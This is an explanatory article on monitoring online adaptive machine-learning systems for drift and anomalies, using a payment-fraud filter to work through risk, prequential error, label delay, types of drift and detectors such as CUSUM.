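# Monitoring online adaptive machine-learning systems for drift and anomalies

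## What an online adaptive system is and where it can be watched

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets them so that the model's predictions match known examples. In the simplest case, developers train the model, test it, release it and then keep the parameters fixed. In an online adaptive system, the model keeps changing in response to the data it receives in use. Spam filters, fraud filters and price-setting software can work this way. The learner is the part of the system that makes predictions and updates itself. A monitor is a separate procedure that watches the learner, its inputs or its results and can raise an alarm.

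Engineers have long monitored ordinary software for slow responses, crashes and outages. These checks are not enough for machine learning, because a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. Adaptive systems are harder still to monitor, because a change in a monitor's readings may come from the learner's own updates as well as from a change in the world, an odd but harmless patch of data or a fault in the learner.

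A payment-fraud filter might label each payment "fraud" or "genuine" and be wrong on 10% of them. If fraudsters then change their methods, the error rate might rise to 30%. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, and real ones look quite different. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) uses bank data in which only about 0.1% of newly added payee accounts were fraudulent, so a model that passed every account would have caught no fraud and still had an error rate of about 0.1%. With data like that, the error rate is almost no help in judging a model, so practitioners instead measure how well it ranks frauds above genuine items.

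### Streams, distributions and risk

The payments form a data stream, a sequence of items that keep arriving with no fixed end. Item t is a pair (xₜ, yₜ). The input xₜ is a list of numbers that encodes details of the payment, such as the amount and the terminal, and yₜ is its outcome, or label, which is either fraud or genuine.

A distribution assigns probabilities to the items that could arrive. The distribution of the inputs, p(x), describes how common each sort of payment is. The conditional distribution p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", describes how outcomes depend on inputs, such as what share of payments that look like x are fraudulent. Statistical theory treats each item as a random draw from the product of these two, the joint distribution p(x, y). Either factor can change without the other. Holiday shopping may change p(x) by bringing larger purchases that are no more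 suspicious than before, while a new scam may change p(y|x) by turning a formerly innocent kind of purchase into a warning sign. Drift is the general word for a lasting change in the distribution.

Loss is a number that scores a single prediction ŷ against the true outcome y. The simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Risk is the expected loss of a model f on a given distribution:

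R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y).

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate, so the fraud filter starts at a risk of 0.10. People can't observe risk directly, so they estimate it by averaging the losses on particular items once their labels arrive.

For an adaptive system, the formula needs one time index for the distribution and another for the model. Rₜ(fₜ) denotes the risk of the model in use at time t on the distribution at time t. This risk can rise from 0.10 to 0.30 because the distribution changed, because an update made the model worse, or both.

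Testing before release is not enough. In the same notation, a release test estimates R₀(f₀), the risk of the original model on data from that time. Drift can make this estimate obsolete even for a frozen model, but a frozen model is still the one that was tested. After a month of updates, f₀ is no longer in service. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) makes the same distinction between static components, which need checking only once, at design time, and adaptive ones, which can be verified at runtime. Researchers raised this problem for adaptive flight controllers in the early 2000s. In 2004, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tried out a verification method on a simulator of a NASA flight controller (*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*). Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, then put one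 monitor at the inputs of such a controller for the F-15 aircraft and another at its outputs.

### Four ways of adapting

The most continuous way is an update after every labelled item. The usual rule is a gradient step,

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss on this item),

where θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. Each step nudges the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the item just seen. A fraud filter with this rule becomes a slightly different filter each time a label arrives, and there is no natural moment at which a person could inspect "the new version".

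Scheduled retraining has such a moment. The operators collect labelled items, fit a new model at fixed intervals and swap it in, and the model stays frozen between swaps. Dasari's *When to Retrain* (2026) describes this as the industry's default. In Amekoe and colleagues' calendar for the bank, the labels for September are complete by the end of October and the new model goes live in early November. Retraining more often adds computing costs, and *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that a new model generally brings a higher risk of its own. The best schedule balances both against the mistakes the old model would keep making.

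Detector-triggered retraining starts when a statistic crosses a threshold. One trigger in Dasari's simulations was an average error above 27% over the last 200 items, for a learner whose usual error was 23.8%. The monitor is then part of the adaptive system, so a false alarm can change the model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls fixed schedules and static thresholds simple but brittle, since a setting that suits one regime can trigger retraining too often or too rarely in another. Retraining also takes time, however it is triggered. In Dasari's main experiments, the old model served another 11 to 520 items while its replacement was being trained and deployed.

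Test-time adaptation uses no labels. In the standard form described in *WISE-ATTA* (2026), unlabelled inputs arrive in batches and the model makes a small update on each batch, usually by entropy minimisation. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. If a fraud filter gives each of its two answers a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at complete certainty it is zero. Lowering entropy makes predictions sharper, whether or not they are correct. TENT, an early and much-cited method, limits the damage by adjusting only a small set of scaling parameters and normalisation statistics. Even so, *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) warns that naive entropy minimisation can lead to overconfidence or to collapse, in which the model predicts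 one or a few classes for every input.

Real systems mix these methods, and the evidence on which works best depends heavily on the set-up. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations. When the learner updated on every item, adding a retraining policy made no practically significant difference in any of 54 comparisons with no retraining. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. Dasari's learner was a simple linear one that received every label immediately, which limits how strongly these results support item-by-item updates.

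Amekoe and colleagues found the opposite on real fraud data with late labels. Over eight months, a batch-trained model (XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees) consistently beat the best of the item-by-item learners. An XGBoost model trained once on three months of data and never updated also did better on average than one retrained every month on that month's data alone. This is probably because fraud is rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a month of roughly 540,000 items contains only about 540 frauds, and a model trained on so few can do worse than an older one trained on more.

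### Testing each item before learning from it

When a fixed test goes out of date, prequential evaluation can replace it by testing the model continuously. The method, whose name is short for "predictive sequential", goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1984. It uses each item of the stream twice, first to test the model and then to train it. The current model predicts ŷₜ from xₜ alone. When yₜ arrives, the evaluator records the loss before the learner updates on the pair. If the learner updated first, it would be scored on an example it had already trained on.

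Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, argue that streams need something of this kind because the standard method, cross-validation, assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution. (Cross-validation splits a fixed data set repeatedly into training and test parts.) Their basic prequential error after i items is the plain average of the losses so far:

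P(i) = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lᵢ) / i.

They calculate that 18,444 items are enough to bring this average within one percentage point of its expected value with 95% probability.

The plain average of all losses reacts too slowly for monitoring. Suppose the fraud filter has handled 10,000 payments at 10% error and then 1,000 at 30%. The expected total is 1,300 mistakes in 11,000 payments, or 11.8%, a rise that is easy to overlook. Gama and colleagues therefore recommend forgetting older losses. A sliding window averages only the last w losses, and with w = 1,000 it would now read about 30%. A fading factor α, slightly below 1, multiplies the weight of every older loss by α each time a new one arrives. With α = 0.999 the reading would be about 22.6%, and the evaluator doesn't need to store old losses. Faster forgetting makes the estimate less precise. Over a window of 100 payments, a filter with a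 steady 10% error will quite often read anywhere from 4% to 16% by chance.

Terminology varies a little. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), for example, uses "prequential" only for the versions with forgetting and calls the plain average "test-then-train".

When a learner updates on every item, each loss in the average comes from a different version of the model. The prequential error therefore accurately measures the service users received over the window, but it only approximates Rₜ(fₜ), the risk of the current model.

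### Four places for a monitor

A monitor can take measurements before the prediction, inside the learner, from the prediction, or from what happens afterwards. For the fraud filter, these measurements are as follows.

| Place | What a monitor can measure | How soon | What stays out of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Amounts, terminals, missing fields | At once | A new link between inputs and fraud, if the inputs look the same |
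| Learner's internal state | Parameter values, size and direction of updates | At each update | Whether a large update is a repair or a fault |
| Outputs | Share of payments flagged, confidence of predictions | At once | Whether the predictions are right |
| Later outcomes | Actual errors | Days to months later | The most recent payments |

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the trade-off between the methods at the top and bottom of this table. Methods that compare input distributions need no labels and can detect a change before it affects performance, but they are more prone to false alarms. Methods that track the error rate relate directly to performance but need labels. Dasari found a clear case of the false-alarm problem in a public card-fraud data set of 590,000 transactions. Between the first and second halves, 190 of the 428 input features had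 shifted by a strict statistical test, yet the model's performance showed no consistent decline, so an alarm about the shift would have been correct but of little use to the people running the filter.

An adaptive model's internal state changes as it learns, which gives analysts a source of information that a frozen model lacks. However, this state can be hard to interpret. Amekoe and colleagues favour models whose workings a person can inspect, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, which represents the effect of each feature as a curve. An analyst can compare these curves from month to month if the model is updated monthly, but this is much harder if it changes after every item.

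Output readings are easy to collect but ambiguous. If the filter normally flags 2% of payments and today flags 6%, the cause may be a wave of fraud or a broken learner. Confidence is an especially poor guide under test-time adaptation, because the updates are designed to raise it.

How well monitoring approaches work in live use is mostly unknown. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 include an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine include an evaluation in live production.

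### How late the outcomes arrive

Error can be measured directly only from later outcomes (labels), which are slow to arrive. Amekoe and colleagues define label delay as the time between an item's arrival and its label's arrival. In online shopping, the label is often a chargeback, in which the card-issuing bank returns the money to the cardholder. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that the cardholder must first notice the misuse and then file a dispute. After the dispute, the chargeback can take up to several weeks or months to reach the merchant, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018).

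Card systems may receive feedback sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real system, 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. These figures measure the time until the card is blocked, not until the chargeback, so they don't contradict the longer chargeback delays.

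Labels for genuine payments take even longer to arrive, because nobody reports a payment that went well. The bank in Amekoe and colleagues' study learned of most frauds within days and automatically labelled everything else "genuine" after 30 days. The labels available in the first week are therefore nearly all frauds, so an error rate computed from them does not measure the error rate on all payments. Prati and de Faria (2026) add in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that in some fields the model's decisions determine which labels ever appear. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Similarly, fraud teams get their quickest labels from investigators. These labels give little information about the frauds the system missed, because investigators check the payments it has flagged. *Streaming Active Learning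 Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains one classifier on investigators' feedback and another on delayed labels, then combines their scores.

Suppose the fraud filter handles 1,000 payments a day and every label takes exactly 30 days to arrive. On the day the fraudsters change their methods, the error rises from 10% to 30%. Over the next 30 days the filter makes about 9,000 mistakes instead of 3,000, but the prequential error stays at 10% because the labels coming in all belong to payments from before the change. When the first labels from after the change arrive, they apply to predictions made by a month-old version of the model, so the monitor can score those predictions only if the system stored them at the time. Because the learner updates on every labelled item, it also spends the month fitting itself more closely to the old kind of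 fraud.

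## Drift, anomaly, novelty and loss of performance

Writers on monitoring often use the word "drift" both for a change in the data and for a drop in a model's performance. A fraud team whose labels arrive a month after the payments can see during that month whether the payments look different, but not whether its filter has got worse. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, first describe concept drift as a shift that lowers a model's performance, then formally define it as any change in the joint distribution p(x, y). The formal definition is more useful for monitoring because it doesn't assume that drift lowers performance.

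### Real drift, virtual drift and class frequencies

A change in p(x, y) must involve a change in p(x), p(y|x) or both. Real drift is a lasting change in p(y|x), the link between inputs and outcomes. Virtual drift is a lasting change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. If both change, the drift is real by this definition, though some researchers call it mixed.

Real drift can occur without any change in the inputs, and no method that monitors only the inputs can then detect it. Suppose a fraud filter always labels a certain kind of payment genuine. This kind makes up a quarter of all payments, and 10% of it is fraudulent. A new scam then raises the fraudulent share to 90% without changing the mix of payments. The filter's error rate on this quarter rises from 10% to 90%, while its error rate on the rest stays at 10%, so its overall error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

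Virtual drift can also raise the error. Suppose the filter is wrong on 5% of small payments and 25% of large ones. In November a quarter of payments are large, so the overall error is 10%. In December half are large, and the error rises to 15%, although the filter is as accurate on each kind of payment as it was in November.

A change in how common fraud is can be harder to classify. If fraud becomes more common, but fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before, then p(y) has changed and p(x|y) has not. Researchers call this label shift. By Bayes' rule, it normally changes p(y|x) too. For example, if a pattern occurs in 20% of fraudulent payments and 2% of genuine ones, a payment with that pattern has a 53% chance of being fraudulent when 10% of all payments are fraudulent, and a 71% chance when 20% are. This is real drift by the definition, even though fraudsters have not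 changed their methods. The overall fraud rate can also change because p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, so a new fraud rate alone does not show which type of drift has occurred.

None of these definitions refers to a cause. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. If a bug sets every country code to zero, p(x) changes as it would if the customers had changed, but the remedy is to fix the bug.

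### The course of a drift over time

In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through intermediate stages, as when the amount of a typical fraud rises from €40 to €60 over a year. In gradual drift, as many writers use the term, each item comes from either the old or the new distribution, and the share from the new one grows, as when one gang after another takes up a scam. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) use "incremental" and "gradual" interchangeably for any slow change in *The Window Dilemma*. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns.

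A holiday season that returns every year is recurring drift when compared with November, but may not be drift when compared with the previous December. Whether a change counts as expected also depends on how much history the model was trained on. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and hospital waiting times, although the data showed no visible seasonal pattern. On weather data, a neural network trained on three months of history had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year. Similarly, a fraud filter that discards data older than three months will treat each December's patterns as new.

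### Anomalies and novelty

An anomaly is a single observation, or a short run of observations, that fits the expected distribution badly. Anomalies can occur without drift, because every realistic distribution includes rare items. If one payment in 1,000 is odd, a filter that handles 1,000 payments a day will process about one odd payment a day, even if the distribution never changes. An anomalous payment isn't necessarily fraudulent, since honest customers sometimes buy strange things.

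Novelty is a kind of input or class that is new to the learner. Shang and colleagues treat it as a cluster of examples of a new class, rather than a lone outlier, and propose a way to distinguish it from drift. They compute a distance for each new item that tends to be larger for novel ones, discard the most distant items up to a preset percentage of the total, and compare the rest with the earlier data. If the rest match, they attribute the change to novelty, and otherwise to drift. The preset percentage looks like a weak point. If a new scam makes up 5% of payments and the test discards only 1%, most of the novel items stay in the comparison and may be mistaken for drift.

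*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* counts the arrival of a new class, such as COVID-19 pneumonia, as a form of concept shift. This is defensible, since the new class used to have zero probability for every input and now has a positive probability for some. But when the new items lie where no earlier inputs fell, the old p(y|x) is undefined there, so real drift can't be distinguished from virtual drift.

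The hardest case is an odd item that turns out to be the first of many. On the day it arrives, an analyst cannot tell the first payment of a new scam from an ordinary odd payment; only repetition provides evidence of a change. If odd payments normally arrive independently at a rate of one a day, five or more will arrive in a day by chance about once in 270 days, so a day with five is a good reason to suspect drift. The analyst can reasonably call the first payment an anomaly, but has to be willing to reclassify it.

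### When a change costs performance

Loss of performance is a rise in Rₜ(fₜ), the risk of the model in use. A frozen model can lose performance only if p(x, y) changes, but a bad update can also damage an adaptive model. Drift may affect some models and not others. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (2022) distinguishes weak from strong model drift by comparing two time windows. Weak model drift means that at least one model performs well (close to the lowest achievable loss) in one window but not in the other. Strong model drift means that no single model performs well in both. Only strong drift guarantees that a model that performed well in the old window must change.

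Two changes can also cancel in the average. If payments are split evenly between online and shops, and the filter's error rate rises from 5% to 15% online but falls from 15% to 5% in shops, the overall rate stays at 10% while online customers get three times as many mistakes. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* reports a real example, though it was caused by unstable models and not drift. Between two runs a month apart, the language model Gemini 3 Pro went from right to wrong on 11 fracture decisions and from wrong to right on eight, and a statistical test found no significant net change. A monitor that tracks only the overall error rate will miss changes like these, so it helps to track the rate separately for each important group.

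### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning roughly that the information available does not determine an answer. Each item i in a stream may come from its own distribution Dᵢ. To test whether Dᵢ differs from Dⱼ, a typical detector takes the window of items from i to j, splits it at some point k and compares the two parts. The parts are only proxies for Dᵢ and Dⱼ, and choosing a k that makes them good proxies requires knowing how the distribution changed, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

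They illustrate this with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean rises in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the data is split in the middle, the means of the two halves differ by only about 5. If it is split near the end, the later part represents the final distribution well, but the earlier part mixes nearly all the previous distributions. The detector's result therefore depends partly on where the data is split.

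They add that there is usually no way to check an alarm, because real streams don't come with a record of when their distributions changed. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that the alarm was right, either. Detectors that raise more alarms also retrain their models more often. In many streams neighbouring items resemble each other, so a freshly trained model does better whether or not the data has drifted.

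The point about the cut is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "ill-posed". If all the items came independently from one distribution, the two parts would differ only by chance, wherever the cut fell, so a difference too large for chance is evidence that the distribution changed somewhere in the window. A detector that tries many cuts has to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. A bad cut distorts the apparent size and date of a change and may hide it, but it does not produce drift where there is none. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves describe the two parts in their example as clearly different.

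This reply is weak because it assumes that the data are independent. In a forest-cover data set that they use, predicting that each label will match the previous one is right 91.4% of the time. Neighbouring windows of such a stream can differ a great deal without any lasting change.

The lack of a record of changes is an obstacle on most live streams, but not all. The INSECTS data sets, which Gower-Winter and colleagues also use, come from an experiment with controlled temperatures and include a version with documented change points. A fraud team also knows the date it redesigned its own payment form.

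The experiments cover 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 items. They compare 12 alternatives with combinations of four detectors and two simple learners that restart from scratch after each alarm. The best combination reached a median rank of 9. Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of decision trees with built-in drift detectors, came first with a median rank of 2. An ordinary random forest with no detector, refitted at regular intervals on all past data, reached 3. In a second round, the two online forests could update only as often as the refitted forests, one of which then had the highest accuracy on all 11 streams.

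These results make a good case against using detectors as the main trigger for retraining, at least where labels come quickly and computing is cheap. They don't bear on whether the detectors found real drifts. If a gain in accuracy is no proof that a detector works, as Gower-Winter and colleagues rightly insist, then the lack of a gain is no proof that it doesn't. And on the INSECTS stream with abrupt changes, detectors did help the simple learners. A tree learner reached 54.9% accuracy without resets, 40.0% with a reset every 60 items, and 60.5% with resets triggered by a detector called DDM. (A reset every 60 items is a harsh schedule for a stream of more than 50,000, so a better-chosen interval might have done as well as the detector.)

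The best response to the dilemma is to specify which time windows are being compared. "Does this week's distribution of payments differ from that of the same week last year?" has a definite answer, whereas "Has the stream drifted?" does not. The definitions of model drift above already take this form. The operator then has to decide which changes matter. Khan and Sadaoui note that large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones may miss gradual drifts, so no single window size suits every purpose. An alarm that omits what the detector compared is hard to interpret. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detectors to report where and how a stream has changed, as well as when.

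### Naming the type of drift

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, describes a monitor that reports the type of change with each alarm, because different types need different responses. Real drift calls for retraining. For virtual drift, Oda recommends reweighting the training data or recalibrating the predicted probabilities. When old and new inputs barely overlap, a case Oda calls "incomparable", the right response is to collect data or start a new reference window.

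The monitor compares a reference window of older items with a window of recent ones. Let Z record which window an item came from. The information that an item carries about Z splits into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in guessing another. The first part is the information the inputs alone give about the window. The second is the information the outcome adds once the inputs are known, and it is exactly zero if p(y|x) has not changed, however far the inputs have moved. Oda estimates both parts by training two classifiers to guess the window, one from x alone and one from x and y, and comparing their losses. With two windows of equal size, the total can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If the first part is close to this limit, the second must be small even if p(y|x) has changed. The monitor therefore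 reports "incomparable" when the first part is above 0.62.

Oda tested the monitor on four families of simulated streams, with ten random versions of each. Each stream had 20,000 items, and any change came halfway through. The rule linking inputs to outcomes changed in two families, SEA and STAGGER. Only the inputs changed in the third, and nothing changed in the fourth. Oda compared the monitor with methods including ADWIN, DDM and Page–Hinkley, which track a model's errors (the next section explains how); D3, which tracks the inputs; and WATCH, a recent method that is also designed to identify the type of change.

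| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed drifts | Delay in items, where detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All rule changes | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% of SEA changes | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |

Oda's monitor also named the type correctly every time. The error-based detectors and D3 scored 50%, but these detectors don't name a type, so Oda scored the response that their alarms imply. That response is always "retrain" for the error-based detectors and always "virtual drift" for D3, so neither could have got both types right.

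Correctly identifying the type of drift saved labels. On the streams where only the inputs changed (virtual drift), retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896, while Oda's policy kept the old model and used no labels. On the streams where the rule changed, the policy retrained and did exactly as well as retraining after every alarm. However, whether it is safe to keep the old model after virtual drift depends on the type of model. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* shows that virtual drift can't cause model drift for flexible methods such as decision trees, but a straight line fitted to a curved relationship may need refitting when the inputs move to another part of the curve.

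The perfect score should be read with some caution. One author designed the method and the simulated streams and re-implemented WATCH for the comparison. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. WATCH was much faster on the sharp STAGGER changes, with delays of 34 to 51 items. The division into types was also less clear outside the simulations. On the INSECTS stream, all five documented changes were mixed, with clear movement in both parts of the sum, and the monitor is designed to report mixed cases as real drift.

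Delayed labels are the larger obstacle for a fraud filter. When Oda delayed labels by 1,000 items, the monitor detected real drift 2,300 items after the change instead of 1,300, but detected virtual drift as quickly as before. With 1,000 payments a day and a 30-day wait for labels, the monitor could report virtual drift promptly but would need an extra month to recognise real drift.

### Does a shift in the inputs predict worse performance?

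Field evidence gives limited support for treating a shift in the inputs as an early sign of failure. Many teams would like to use it this way because inputs are available immediately and labels are not.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, using a model that detects 14 findings. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. During the first wave of COVID-19, the average AUROC stayed roughly stable, but a test that compared images and model outputs from different months detected the arrival of the disease, with some delay. They conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. The result also shows that a drift alarm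 does not reliably indicate a loss of performance.

The stable average is limited evidence of safety. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not measure whether the model recognised the new disease. The average also hid differences between findings. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. Whether the drift test raised an alarm depended heavily on factors unrelated to harm, such as sample size. With 500 images per sample, the test never detected an increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it did so only when the additional men reached 40% of the new sample.

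*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that a detectable shift can be harmless. The last layer of the paper's X-ray classifiers multiplies a list of internal values by a matrix of weights to produce the outputs. Some changes to the internal values multiply to zero, so they do not affect the outputs. When Badea and colleagues made six such changes, a monitor of the internal values raised an alarm every time, and a monitor of the outputs never did.

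They then distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blurring and rotation. The monitor of internal values alarmed in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Neither signal based on internal values predicted the rise in the Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes) better than guessing the average rise. The shift in the average predicted probability did, with less than half the error. But one of the signals based on internal values best predicted the loss of AUROC, so a signal's usefulness depends on which kind of harm the operator cares about. The distortions were artificial. Both classifiers also fell short of a quality threshold set in advance, though two other networks that met it gave the same result for harmless changes.

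*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) also found that images from two real outside sites were very different from the training data, but that the model got substantially worse at only one of the sites.

The most widely repeated figure on ageing models is that 91% of them degrade. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* and NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) both cite it. It comes from Vela and colleagues, who applied four standard types of model to 32 data sets and saw degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model type and data set. They trained each model on one year of data and divided its mean squared error on later data by its error at the time of training.

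This result is much narrower than the headlines suggest. All the models predicted quantities, such as a delay or a share price, and none was updated after training, so the figure does not apply to adaptive systems. Vela and colleagues give no numerical criterion for degradation. The data sets are also not very independent, as 15 cover US airports and 11 cover stocks. The more useful finding is that different models degraded differently on the same data. On one weather data set, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate throughout, so drift in the data can't be the whole explanation.

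Dividing later error by earlier error also mixes up two causes, since the model may have gone stale or the later period may simply be harder to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) separates them by comparing the old model with one trained in the same period as the test data. Its measure of ageing is

(AUROC of the current model − AUROC of the old model) / (AUROC of the current model − 0.5).

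If guessing scores 0.50, a current model scores 0.80 and an old one scores 0.77 on the same data, the old model's advantage over guessing is 10% smaller than the current model's.

The size of the loss varies widely in other studies. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on single years of Hong Kong hospital data and tested them all on the same patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data scored an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data, and the model trained on 2013 data scored highest. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a sepsis prediction model fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is close to guessing. *Drift Happens* (2026), which used dated yearbook photographs, reports one model that lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on later data and others that gained about five. Most models may well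 degrade if nobody updates them, but knowing this gives a fraud team little idea of how much or how soon.

A fraud example shows why the comparison with a current model matters. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used what appears to be the same public card-fraud data as Dasari. Between 54% and 70% of the input features had shifted in each of four later periods. The AUROC of a supervised model (one trained on labels) did not fall significantly, and a test much like Oda's found no change in p(y|x). But the F1 score of an isolation forest, which uses no labels and flags payments that are easy to separate from the rest, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

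Ageing of the model explains only about 0.02 of the 0.07 fall in F1, although the fall looks like harm from virtual drift. Even the best retrained isolation forest reached an F1 of only 0.22 in the last period. Most of the rest of the fall occurred because frauds in that period were harder to find by this method. They were also somewhat rarer, which lowers F1 by itself.

Performance can also suffer when the inputs seem stable. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, neither the predictors nor the frequency of the outcome changed significantly in a later group of patients, and the AUROC stayed at 0.88, but the predicted probabilities had become clearly too high and too extreme. The later group had only 152 patients, so the significance tests could easily have missed a moderate shift.

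Much of this evidence comes from medical images and may not apply to payments. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that shifts in images mostly affect p(x), because people label the same picture consistently, whereas in tabular data p(y|x) often changes because important variables are missing. Payment data, for example, don't record what fraudsters are planning. If p(y|x) often changes in fraud data generally, monitoring the inputs will miss more of the damaging changes there than the X-ray studies suggest.

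## How detectors raise alarms, and how often they are right

A detector is a rule that turns a stream of measurements into alarms. After each payment, it either raises an alarm or waits for more evidence. A detector that reacts quickly raises more false alarms, because a filter with a steady 10% error rate sometimes makes a run of mistakes that looks just like the start of a change. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

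The statistician Gary Lorden formalised this trade-off in 1971. He set a minimum, γ, for the mean number of items before a false alarm, then looked for the rule with the shortest delay (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024, a review of his work). He measured delay in the worst case, where the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the data that leave the detector slowest to detect it (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022).

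### CUSUM on the fraud filter

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a rule that E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the fraud filter's error rate is 10% before a change and 30% after it, and that every label arrives at once. A mistake is then three times as likely after the change as before it (0.3/0.1), and a correct answer is 0.78 times as likely (0.7/0.9). CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

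- a mistake adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10;
- a correct answer adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25.

If the sum would fall below zero, the rule resets it to zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + the amount for item t).

If the sum starts at zero, the answers right, wrong, right, right, wrong bring it to 0, 1.10, 0.85, 0.60 and 1.70 in turn. About four right answers cancel one wrong answer.

The floor at zero keeps a long period of low error from hiding a later change. At 10% error, the sum falls by an average of 0.12 per payment. Without the floor, it would stand at about −1,160 after 10,000 payments. If the filter's error rate then rose to 30%, the sum would take about 7,600 more payments to return to zero.

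CUSUM raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. A threshold of ln γ guarantees a mean of at least γ items before a false alarm, so for γ = 10,000 the threshold is ln(10,000) = 9.21. After the change, the sum gains on average

0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154

per payment (using unrounded values), so it takes about 9.21/0.154 = 60 payments to reach the threshold.

The figure 0.154 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two error distributions, which measures how much evidence of the change each item provides on average. In general, the delay for large γ is about ln γ divided by this divergence (*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, 2023). The same paper reports that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's problem, meaning that no rule with the same minimum time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay.

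Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, protection against false alarms is cheap. Each tenfold increase in γ costs about 15 payments of extra delay:

| Guaranteed mean number of items before a false alarm | Threshold | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.61 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | 75 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 90 |

How often an alarm is right also depends on how often real changes occur. Suppose the filter handles 1,000 payments a day and fraudsters change their methods four times a year. If false alarms are as frequent as the guarantee allows, γ = 10,000 gives about 36 a year, and only one alarm in ten will be right. With γ = 1,000,000, a false alarm will occur about every three years, and more than nine alarms in ten will be right. The guarantee is very cautious in this example, since the true mean time to a false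 alarm at a threshold of 9.21 is well over 100,000 payments.

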